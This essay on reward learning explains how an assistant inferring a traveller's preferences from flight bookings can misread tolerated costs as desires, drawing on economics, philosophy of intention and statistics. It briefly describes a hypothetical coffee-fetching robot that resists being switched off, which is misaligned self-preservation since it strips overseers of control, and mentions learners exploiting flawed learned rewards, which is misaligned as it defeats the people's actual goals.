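# Accepted Costs in Reward Learning: When a Tolerated Tradeoff Is Read as a Desire

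## How does an assistant learn what someone wants from what they choose?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants from their behaviour or judgements, then acts on the estimate. Engineers use it because they often cannot specify the goal themselves. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers but did not believe they could say exactly how much each of these counts, and it is easier to infer this from watching someone drive.

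Inferring what people want from what they choose can go wrong because people choose options as a whole, and most options have drawbacks. An *accepted cost* is a foreseen part of a chosen option that the person would rather be without but puts up with for the sake of something else, such as a long layover on a cheap ticket or street noise outside a flat close to work. A system that has only the choice to go on can mistake the accepted cost for part of what attracted the person.

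### A traveller and her bookings

Take a traveller who regularly books cheap flights with long layovers, and a booking assistant, a piece of software that learns from her bookings. The money a flight saves her and the hours she spends waiting are *features*, meaning measurable properties of an option. A *weight* is the number saying how much one more unit of a feature adds to or takes from the option's value. For this traveller each $100 saved is worth +1 and each layover hour −0.3. Together the weights make up her *true reward*, the function that scores outcomes by what she actually wants:

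r = 1 × (hundreds of dollars saved) − 0.3 × (layover hours)

With these weights, she will spend an extra hour in an airport whenever it saves her more than $30. Suppose one of her usual routes has three flights, and we measure savings against the most expensive one.

| Flight | Fare | Saved | Layover | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop | $500 | $0 | 0 hours | 0 |
| Short layover | $400 | $100 | 2 hours | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
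| Long layover | $300 | $200 | 4 hours | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |

The $300 flight suits her best, even though she dislikes its four-hour layover. A nonstop flight at the same fare would score 2, and she would take it, but no airline sells one on this route.

The assistant estimates the true reward from the bookings, because it has no access to the numbers 1 and −0.3. The *learned reward* is this estimate.

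*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant very similar to this one. Each flight had eight numbers covering carrier, price and the like, and each user had eight matching weights, each set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. As with the traveller, the reward was the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Pairs of online workers then played a booking game. One player held the secret weights and described the flight she wanted out of three, and the other had to work out her tastes well enough to book correctly from new sets of three. The paper opens with an example of an accepted cost, in which a user asks for the JetBlue flight, which happens to be expensive. A model that saw only the chosen flight would guess that she may like expensive JetBlue flights, but she may prefer cheap flights and care more about the airline.

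### What a booking reveals

The classic formal account of learning from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer behaviour by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he meant to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far, but they still use people's choices to infer what they prefer among the available options. This inference is called *revealed preference*.

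*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes revealed preference in terms of bundles, which list a quantity for each good. A consumer who picks bundle x when she could have had bundle y reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson added a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a consumer who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal one for y over x on another occasion. In 1950, the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to chains of choices with his strong axiom. Under this axiom, a consumer who has revealed a preference for x over y and for y over z should not reveal one for z over x, and the same holds for longer chains.

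When a traveller books a $300 flight with a four-hour wait instead of a $500 flight with no wait, an assistant can correctly infer that she prefers that combination of price and waiting time. It can't infer how she feels about the wait itself, because she never had the chance to choose between waiting four hours and not waiting at the same fare.

A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows more plainly that consistent choices can leave open whether a buyer wants every part of what she chose. If a finite record of purchases at known prices passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test, then some utility function explains it, and at least one such function rises with the quantity of every good. Demuynck and Hjertstrand conclude that nobody can test whether a buyer's utility rises this way when she faces an ordinary linear budget, in which each unit of a good costs the same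 however many she buys. Suppose a shopper throws one of her purchases away as soon as she gets home. If her shopping is consistent, her receipts still fit a function in which she values the thing she threw away. The theorem concerns goods that cost money, so it does not apply directly to layovers.

Inferring what someone wants in one respect from their choices between whole options therefore takes a further assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes total preferences, which rank options all things considered, from partial preferences, which rank them in one respect, such as price or comfort. The usual way to connect the two is to give each respect a numerical value and take a weighted sum. The traveller's reward does this, and so presupposes that an hour of waiting is equally bad for her whatever the fare. Some philosophers doubt that partial preferences come first.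 Robert Nozick held that people assign weights to their reasons in the course of deciding, so no finished set of weights exists beforehand. The example stipulates the traveller's weights, which makes an assistant's errors easy to measure, but a researcher studying a real passenger would have to argue that such weights exist.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task herself, as the traveller does each time she makes a booking on her own. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program starts from a reward and finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well. Rudolf Kálmán posed the inverse problem in 1964 under another name. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement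 learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The large number of such functions turned out to be a problem.

The method nonetheless works at large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from the trips of people using the app for navigation, over a road network with about 200 million states. Its features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. Its suggestions matched the exact route people took 15.9% more often for cars and 24.1% more often for two-wheelers than the earlier method's did. A driver choosing a road weighs traffic, hills, safety and scenery together, much as the traveller weighs fare against waiting, but the record shows only which road the driver took.

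*Comparisons* require less of a person than demonstrations, since she only has to pick one of two options. *Preference-based reward learning* fits a reward function to these picks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the contractors only had to recognise the better attempt, without demonstrating a backflip themselves.

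A *correction* changes what the machine is already doing. For example, someone pushes a robot's arm onto a different path, or the traveller replaces the flight the assistant put in her basket with another.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey learning from demonstrations, from preferences and from explicitly stated goals as separate families of methods. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, had already shown that demonstrations, comparisons and corrections can all be treated as choices from a *choice set*, meaning the options the person could actually have chosen or those the learner assumes she could. For a comparison, the set is the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it is everything the person might have done instead. For a correction, it is every push she might have given the robot, with each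 push standing for the path the robot would then follow. Only the comparison's set is recorded, so the designer has to guess the other two, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, an assistant that counts a sold-out nonstop flight among a traveller's options will read her booking of another flight as a rejection of the nonstop.

### From scores to probabilities

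People do not pick their best option every time, so most of these methods predict choices only with some probability. For two options the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A chosen over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. Let A be the $300 flight with the long layover, which has a true reward of 0.8, and let B be the nonstop, which has a true reward of 0. Then exp 0.8 is about 2.23 and exp 0 is 1, so the traveller chooses A with probability 2.23 / 3.23, or about 0.69. When all three flights are offered, the denominator has three terms, and the probabilities are 47% for the long layover, 32% for the short one and 21% for the nonstop.

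The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which trains a reward model for self-driving cars on people's judgements of which of two drives was more ethical, writes it directly as a function of that difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The assistant can therefore measure savings from either $500 or $1,000, because changing the baseline adds the same amount to both scores.

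Scaling up both of the traveller's weights makes her choices more consistent. If both weights double, she still trades an hour for $30, but the probability that she takes the $300 flight over the nonstop rises from 0.69 to 0.83. Jeon and colleagues represent consistency with a separate number that multiplies the reward, and for the traveller that number is 1.

The assistant learns the traveller's weights by using the formula in reverse. It starts with arbitrary weights, calculates how probable they make each of her actual choices, and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. The result can be no better than the formula's description of how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites earlier studies in which modelling people's uncertainty or mistakes improved the estimated reward, but notes that they all assumed a person's way of choosing is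 fixed over time. That assumption does not fit a traveller who has yet to find out how bad a nine-hour layover is.

### A mistake in two steps

On the traveller's usual route, every $100 saved comes with exactly two more hours of waiting. A learned reward that ignores money and gives each layover hour +0.2 would score the three flights 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the same as her true reward. Both rewards would therefore predict the same choice probabilities, and we could not distinguish them however many bookings she made from this menu.

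If the assistant settles on the wrong one, it has mistakenly given layovers a positive value, and it will then book longer ones. Offered two flights on a new route that both save $200, one with a two-hour layover and the other with a nine-hour layover, it picks the nine-hour layover. By the traveller's own weights, that flight is worth −0.7 to her, while the two-hour one is worth 1.4.

The two steps need separate study because the first can happen without the second. On the old route, an assistant with the wrong weights still books the $300 flight the traveller would have booked, so she has no complaint. Abbeel and Ng use this fact to give a guarantee for their algorithm, which searches for behaviour whose features match the expert's on average. If the assistant's bookings on average save as much money and involve as much waiting as the traveller's own, their average value to her is the same,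 whatever her weights are. The guarantee holds even if the algorithm never recovers the true reward, and Abbeel and Ng say it may not. The traveller's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has her weights right.

The damage in the second step also depends on factors that have little to do with how the assistant learned, such as which flights a new route offers and how widely the assistant searches. The Google Maps system separates the steps by design. It computes and stores the learned reward of every road segment in advance, and a separate search program then finds the best-scoring route for each request. One learned reward can therefore serve any destination, and an error in it would carry over to all of them.

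Christiano and colleagues also treat learning the reward and pursuing it as separate processes, but they run both at once and keep asking people for new comparisons as the system's behaviour changes. They found that this stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. An assistant that learns once from old bookings and then buys tickets unsupervised does not have this check.

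## How does accepting something differ from wanting it?

The booking assistant goes wrong when it treats a wait that the traveller accepts as one she wants. Philosophers have long distinguished accepting something from wanting it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Any sensible person would do this to save himself and his crew, Aristotle writes. He calls such actions mixed. The captain acts voluntarily, because he moves his own limbs and could refrain, but nobody would choose to throw cargo away for its own sake.

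The captain and the traveller both bear an accepted cost, but the captain throws the cargo away to save the ship, whereas the traveller's wait is only a side effect of choosing the cheap ticket. Di Nucci, in *Aristotle and Double Effect*, relies on this difference when he compares Aristotle's examples with the doctrine of double effect, the principle that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when they may not cause it as a means. He concludes that the doctrine does not cover cases like the captain's, because the captain intends the loss of his cargo as a means. People can therefore intend something they would rather be without, so an assistant cannot infer what someone wants from their intentions alone.

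### Choosing a package without intending every part

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) distinguishes consequences a person intends directly from those he intends only obliquely. He directly intends a consequence if the prospect of it helped cause him to act. He obliquely intends it if he thought it likely but the prospect did not help cause him to act. Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he intended the king's death obliquely. If he shot out of hatred, he intended the death directly, as his ultimate aim. If he shot in order to rob the body, he intended the death directly but only "mediately", for the sake of something further. The captain likewise intends the loss of his cargo mediately, while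 the traveller intends her layover obliquely.

Bentham's distinction depends on what moved the person, which nobody else can see. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what intentions do, in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, gives an observer more to look for. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, summarises three marks. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about, cannot rationally plan anything incompatible with it, and usually tries to achieve it. The traveller's attitude to her layover has none of these marks. She does not look for ways to make sure of four hours in the airport, she is free to take a shorter connection, and if her first flight lands late and cuts the wait to two hours, she does nothing to lengthen it again.

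Even so, she thought about the wait and booked the flight. Bratman called the resulting difficulty the problem of the package deal, and Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents it as a conflict between three plausible claims:

- A rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
- If she considered that side effect in making her decision, she decided on it too.
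- She intends whatever she decides to do.

The last two claims together imply that the traveller intends to wait, which contradicts the first. Bratman rejects the last claim, arguing that people choose between whole scenarios but may intend only part of the one they choose.

Rozeboom's argument implies that the traveller decided on the wait and did not merely expect it. A settled decision, Rozeboom argues, includes "deliberate toleration" of its costs, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. Rozeboom gives the case of a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview and treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts will happen. Rozeboom thinks he has not fully made up his mind, because he is not yet willing to bear the cost. "Deliberate toleration" describes an accepted cost well,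 since a person can be willing to bear something while still regarding it as a drawback.

Bratman's account of which parts of a choice are left out of the intention is less convincing. He held that people have personal policies, such as a policy against killing innocents, which keep certain side effects out of their intentions. Rozeboom objects that a person with no relevant policy would then have no reason to leave anything out, and few travellers have a policy about waiting in airports. He proposes that people give each option a purpose while they are still deliberating. The traveller intends that, if she decides to book the $300 flight, she will do so to save money. When she then decides to book it, she also accepts the wait, which was never part of that purpose.

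Peet finds this hard to accept, because he thinks intentions are the conclusions of practical reasoning. He suggests instead that people intend one thing rather than another. In his example, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would take any chance to keep pumping while they survived. Similarly, the traveller intends to wait four hours rather than pay $500, but she does not intend to wait four hours rather than fly nonstop for $300.

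Bratman, Rozeboom and Peet disagree about what an intention is, but none of them would let an assistant conclude from the traveller's choice of flight that she was aiming at every feature of it.

### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a definition precise enough to apply to software. In the simple version it builds on, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends them to grow.

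Side effects do not meet this condition. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were certain to come anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to burn anyway.

The same pattern holds for the traveller. Her $300 flight is worth 0.8 to her and the $500 nonstop is worth 0. She intends the $200 saving, because a nonstop that also saved her $200 would be worth 2, more than her $300 flight. She does not intend the four-hour wait, because adding it to the nonstop would lower the nonstop's value to −1.2.

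An agent intends the means to its goal whether or not it likes them. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that must get beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off to fetch coffee. It intends all of these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen without its help. Aristotle's captain, who throws his cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm, also intends to lose the cargo, because he would not need to act if a wave were certain to carry it off.

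The simple version needs two refinements. First, Ward and colleagues allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would have persuaded her. The set leaves out the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, because the other three outcomes are enough without it. Second, an outcome counts as intended only in the circumstances where the agent's action was meant to produce it. If a spy sends a signal to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, but the signal fails and a submarine wanders in by chance, the spy has not intentionally caused that.

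The full definition compares the agent's policy π, its rule for what to do in each circumstance, with another policy π′ that it could have followed. It uses a causal model of the situation as the agent believes it to be. Let Y be a set of outcomes and W the circumstances in which we hold them fixed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in Y, in a circumstance in W, if for some π′

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y held, in W, at the values π would have produced

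and if the inequality fails for any smaller choice of Y or W.

Because the definition requires only one suitable alternative, whether an agent counts as intending something depends on what else she could have done. Suppose an airline adds a $280 flight with a nine-hour layover to the traveller's options. It saves her $220 and is worth 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5, so she still books the $300 flight. But if the new flight had only a four-hour wait, it would be worth 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, which is more than the $300 flight's 0.8. By the definition, she now intends her four-hour wait. This reasonably explains why she turned down the nine-hour flight, since the four-hour wait was the attraction of the flight she took, but it doesn't show that she likes waiting.

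Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version for when nobody knows the agent's beliefs or goals. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call an ambulance. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended him to get help.

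The method worked less well in another trial. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the method implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the added sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make C-4, which was all it was meant to change.

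### The removal test

A more direct way to find out whether someone wants a feature of the option she chose is a removal test, in which we suppose the feature is gone and she loses nothing else. If she would still choose the option and be happier with it, and she foresaw the feature when she chose, the feature is an accepted cost.

For a reward that is a weighted sum, the change in value is easy to calculate. If an option has an amount f of some feature, and w is the weight on that feature, then

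value without the feature − value with it = −w × f

Removing the four-hour layover from the $300 flight raises its value from 0.8 to 2, a gain of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The weight on layover time is therefore negative, whereas it would be positive if removing the layover lowered the flight's value. The first question isn't enough to determine the sign, because the traveller would also keep booking the flight if it lost something she was indifferent to or mildly enjoyed.

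Writers on double effect have long used a similar idea as a moral rule. One standard formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes, requires a person who could get the good effect without the bad one to do so. The removal test turns this into a factual question about whether the person would prefer to get the good effect alone. The test sorts the main cases as follows.

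| Case | Example | Still choose the option without it? | Gladder without it? | Accepted cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired end | The $200 saving | No | No | No |
| Disliked means | Throwing the cargo overboard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseen side effect | The four-hour layover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unforeseen side effect | Drilling in the terminal that nobody had mentioned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matter of indifference | The colour of the seats | Yes | No difference | No |

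The captain answers as if his ship would survive the storm with the cargo aboard, because the test removes the means (throwing the cargo overboard) but keeps the end (saving the ship). A learner that sees only behaviour cannot apply this test as easily, and means also raise mathematical problems of their own.

The drilling bothers the traveller as much as it would if she had expected it, but she never agreed to put up with it. If an assistant assumes that she knew about the noise and accepted it for a lower fare, it will underestimate how much she minds noise.

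People can also welcome a side effect that played no part in their reasons. Rozeboom describes an employee who asks for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. She is pleased that the request will also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. She would still ask without the distraction, though a little less gladly. A positive weight on the distraction would be correct here, even though the distraction does not explain her choice.

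### Where the test strains

Some features are hard to remove even in imagination. The captain needs the weight off his ship but has no use for the loss of the goods, so one could call the loss only a side effect of lightening the ship. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it. The problem matters less for an assistant, because the loss is an accepted cost whether it is a means or a side effect. But someone still has to decide what to remove in the imagined case. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient regrets the disability, but an amputation that leaves the leg in place makes no sense. It is more useful to imagine a drug that would save the patient without surgery.

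The answer can also depend on the amount removed. The traveller would be glad to lose three of her four hours, but if she lost all four she would have no time to change planes. A single weight on layover hours cannot represent both facts. Applying the test to one hour at a time is safer than applying it to the whole layover.

Another difficulty, which Ward and colleagues met with GPT-4, is that a change meant to affect one thing may affect others. If a website offers the traveller a nonstop flight for $300, she may suspect that the airline is unsafe or that the fare excludes her luggage. She might then refuse because she distrusts the offer, and an assistant could easily misread her refusal as a fondness for layovers.

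### How people read each other's costs

People constantly infer what others want from what they put up with, and they usually get the direction of the preference right. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people do this by assuming that others choose the option with the greatest reward minus cost. If someone accepts a cost to reach a goal, the goal must be worth at least that much to her. If she refuses a higher cost, the goal is worth less to her than that cost. An observer who sees the traveller wait four hours to save $200 would conclude that she cares a good deal about $200.

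Babies appear to reason this way before their first birthday. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an animated character that jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For another target, it jumped the medium barrier and refused only a high one. When the character could then choose between the targets, the infants looked longer if it went to the one it had done less to reach, a sign that they expected it to choose the other. Two more experiments, with ramps and gaps instead of barriers, gave the same result.

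An observer who reasons like this cannot make the booking assistant's mistake, because she assumes from the start that jumping and waiting count against an option. She then learns how much the goal is worth. This works well as long as the assumption is true. If she is certain that jumping is a cost and watches someone who enjoys it, she will attribute the value they get from the jump to the target.

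Adults are less reliable when they judge whether someone brought about a side effect intentionally. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman who approves a programme purely for profit and says he does not care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82% of readers said he harmed it intentionally. When it helps the environment, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read a story about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill. Of those who read the harmful version, 77% said he caused the harm intentionally, and of those who read the helpful version, 70% said he did not cause the benefit intentionally. Across both experiments, readers gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame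 and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

Some philosophers suspect that readers say "intentionally" only because they have no other way to condemn the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him. Two blamed him for knowingly harming the environment, but one added that he did so intentionally and the other that he did not. Of the participants, 52.2% ranked the "intentionally" statement first and 20.9% the one denying it, although either would have let them express disapproval. According to the University of Illinois, the psychologist Sean Laurent instead proposes that people answer a different question when they judge harm than when they judge help.

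Knobe's experiments show that a side effect's badness changes how people describe someone's state of mind. A designer who asks human judges whether a user brought something about "intentionally" may therefore get answers that partly reflect the judges' moral opinion of it. The experiments do not show that people think the chairman wants the damage. Peet points to further work by Knobe in which most people called a side effect intentional but avoided saying that the agent intended it. The chairman also does not care what happens to the environment, so by the removal test he is indifferent to the damage, whereas the traveller minds her layover.

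### Costs that people want

The harder objection is that some apparent costs are part of the attraction. A mountaineer does not want a helicopter ride to the summit, because the effort of climbing is part of the appeal. An assistant that assumes effort, pain, expense and travel time are always costs will sometimes be wrong.

Effort is the best-known example. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA effect*, had some participants assemble a plain storage box and gave others the same box already assembled. The builders bid an average of $0.78 for their box and the others $0.48. The builders seem to have valued having made something, since the effect disappeared when participants in other experiments took their work apart or failed to finish it. The higher bids therefore don't show that the builders enjoyed the labour. Under a removal test, the effort would still count as wanted in such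 cases, because no one can take it away and leave the builder's achievement intact.

People can also want pain. Scott, Cayla and Cova (2017), in *Selling Pain to the Saturated Self*, studied people who pay to enter an obstacle race with electric shocks, fire and freezing water. They concluded that the pain brought participants' attention back to their bodies and gave them a temporary escape from themselves. Removing the pain would therefore remove part of what the race offered them. But this conclusion comes from fieldwork with people who had chosen an extreme event, so it is weak evidence about ordinary exercise. Someone who jogs for her health may well be delighted to keep the benefits without the sore knees, while another runner on the same track may want the pain.

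People who buy things for status may want the high price itself. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people value a handmade silver spoon over a cheap machine-made one largely because it is expensive, though it is no better for eating soup. Nelissen and Meijers (2011), in *Social benefits of luxury brands as costly signals of wealth and status*, found that such spending can bring social benefits. In one of their experiments, a woman asked shoppers to take part in a survey, and 52% agreed when her sweater had a designer logo, compared with 13% when it had none.

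The removal test separates the price a buyer pays for a handbag from the price other people think she paid, which usually go together. Most buyers would be glad of a secret discount, but a public one would take away some of what they were paying for. The money is then an accepted cost, and the reputation for having spent it is the desired end. An assistant that finds the same handbag for half the price has done well if nobody else can get the offer, but badly if everyone can.

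Travel comes closest to the booking assistant's problem. In *How derived is the demand for travel?* (2001), Mokhtarian and Salomon suggested asking people whether they would rather teleport to their destination, which is a removal test for the journey. In *The positive utility of the commute* (2001), Redmond and Mokhtarian asked about 1,300 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area how long their ideal commute would be. The average was 16 minutes, so many people evidently wanted some journey between home and work. Respondents may have been giving the shortest commute they thought realistic, which would exaggerate their liking for travel. But if the answers are even roughly sincere, the same person can like a ten-minute commute and dislike an hour-long one, and a fixed rule that travel is undesirable will not fit that person.

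These examples show that an assistant cannot use a fixed list to tell which features are costs. The distinction between accepting and wanting still holds, because in each case one can ask whether the person would be happier without the feature. The answer depends on the person, the amount of the feature, and what else would disappear with it.

### Do people have preferences about the parts at all?

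A defender of revealed preference can object to the distinction between accepting and wanting. Gul and Pesendorfer (2008), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economic models are about choices, so evidence about mental processes cannot refute them. On this view, the traveller prefers the $300 flight with a wait to the $500 flight without one, and there is no further fact about the wait for an economist to get wrong. Peet gives this view some support in his work on intention, where he notes that a person can desire something without comparing it to anything, whereas a preference is always for one thing over another.

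The defence succeeds for an assistant that only predicts choices from the old menu. There the wrong learned reward predicts choices as well as the true one, and a strict revealed-preference theorist would see no error in it. The error appears once someone values the parts of an option separately, which an assistant must do to rank new flights.

The theorist can accept that much without making any claim about minds. The removal test is a choice between two whole options, a $300 flight with a four-hour wait and a $300 flight without one, and the traveller would take the second. The assistant's error is then a false prediction about a choice the traveller has not yet been offered. Someone who believes in desires for the separate parts will say that the prediction failed because the assistant misunderstood what she wanted. The two descriptions mostly have the same implications for designing an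 assistant, but they differ when nobody could ever offer the alternative, such as a builder's achievement without the work of building.

The opposite mistake is also harmful. Suppose a second traveller likes to spend a few hours in an unfamiliar city and values each layover hour at +0.3. She can choose between a nonstop flight and one with a four-hour layover, both of which save her $200. The nonstop is worth 2 to her and the other flight 3.2. If her assistant assumes that everyone dislikes layovers, it books the nonstop and leaves her 1.2 worse off. The first traveller would lose the same amount if an assistant assumed that everyone likes layovers and booked her the flight with the four-hour wait.

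The two errors differ in how far they can go and in how easily people notice them. An assistant that wrongly avoids layovers can only cut them to zero, whereas one that overvalues them can seek longer ones. But overvaluing layovers is easier to notice, because a traveller stuck in an airport for nine hours knows that something has gone wrong. The woman who would have liked an afternoon in Lisbon gets a quick, cheap flight and has nothing obvious to complain about. If she keeps accepting these bookings, her record will fill up with nonstop flights that look like evidence that she prefers them.

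## When does a choice make a cost look like a benefit?

The removal test would show that the traveller dislikes waiting, but an assistant that has only her bookings cannot run it. On her usual route, every $100 she saves comes with two more hours of layover. Each such step is worth 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 to her, so she tends to take it, and savings and longer waits always appear together in her record. An assistant that learns from this record can learn a *wrong-signed weight*, meaning a positive weight on a feature she dislikes or a negative weight on a feature she likes.

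This can happen in at least four ways. The assistant may not see the benefit that made her put up with the wait, or it may see both the benefit and the wait but be unable to tell how much each contributed to her choice. It may also be wrong about which flights she could have booked, or about what she knew when she booked.

### A benefit the assistant cannot see

Suppose the assistant's records list layover hours but not fares, perhaps because another company handles the payments. Each hour of waiting costs the traveller 0.3 but also brings her $50 in savings, which is worth 0.5. The assistant credits the hour with both effects:

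learned weight on an hour = −0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = +0.2

The same reasoning gives a general formula:

learned weight on the cost = true weight on the cost + (weight on the benefit × slope)

The slope is the number of extra units of the benefit that come, on average, with each extra unit of the cost. To derive the formula, call the hours h and the saving s, and write s = 0.5h + u, where u is whatever part of the saving the hours do not predict. The traveller's reward is then

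s − 0.3h = (0.5h + u) − 0.3h = 0.2h + u

A learner that sees only h fits 0.2h and treats u as noise.

Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves it for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model by minimising squared errors. The formula is exact in that case, and the proof uses only algebra, with no assumptions about how the data arose.

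The learned weight on a disliked feature turns positive when the benefit's weight times the slope exceeds the harm from the cost. For the traveller, this happens when an hour of waiting saves more than $30 on average, which is also the rate at which she becomes willing to wait. If the benefit always comes in fixed proportion to the cost, the learned weight turns positive exactly when the package is worth accepting. A learner that cannot observe the benefit will then always get the sign wrong for a person who accepts the package for that reason. This is true even if she dislikes the cost more, as long as she still accepts. Someone with a true weight of −0.45 per hour who took the same flights would get a learned weight of +0.05.

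The conclusion depends on the fixed proportion. Suppose instead that the traveller flies ten routes equally often, each with a choice between a nonstop and a flight with a two-hour layover. The layover saves her $20 on nine routes and $200 on the tenth. The average saving is $19 an hour, so the formula gives −0.3 + 0.19 = −0.11. She usually accepts the wait on the tenth route, but the assistant still learns that she dislikes waiting, because it also observes her turning down layovers that save only $20.

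### From straight lines to choice probabilities

An assistant that predicts choices with the Bradley-Terry formula is fitting what statisticians call a logit model, and for these models the omitted-benefit formula is usually only approximate. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, shows that leaving out a feature also shrinks the remaining weights. The learned weight is roughly the one from the linear formula multiplied by

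√(3.29 / (3.29 + b²v))

Here b is the weight on the missing benefit, v is the variance of the part of the benefit that the cost does not predict, and 3.29 is the variance of the random term in a logit model. On the traveller's usual route the savings follow the hours exactly, so v is 0, the factor is 1 and the learned weight is +0.2. If the savings scattered around that line with a standard deviation of $100, the factor would be 0.88 and the learned weight about +0.18. The weights shrink because choices driven by unseen savings look random to the assistant.

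The factor is always positive, so it cannot change a weight's sign, but it is an approximation. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, simulated 100 samples of 3,000 choices and left out one of two unrelated features. The formula predicted that the other feature's weight would fall to 0.70 of its value, but on average it fell to 0.664. When the missing feature could take only two values, the weight fell to about 0.61. Cramer attributes the gap between the predicted and simulated results to the noise no longer having the shape the model assumes.

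A lopsided benefit can even make the linear formula give the wrong sign. If the layover on the traveller's tenth route saved her $560 instead of $200, the average saving would rise to $37 an hour, and the linear formula would give a weight of +0.07. But she would accept the layover only 46% of the time over all ten routes, so a logit model with hours as its only input would fit a negative weight, about −0.08. The large saving on one route raises the average a great deal, but it can add only one acceptance in ten. The linear formula therefore predicts the sign reliably only when the benefit stays roughly in proportion to the cost.

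Omitting a feature causes further problems when a menu has three or more options. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which concerns a statistical model of how social networks change, reports that dropping a feature unrelated to the others shrank all the remaining coefficients by about the same proportion. If the missing feature is related to the others, as fares are to layovers, the omission also violates the logit assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. The model then misrepresents how the options compete.

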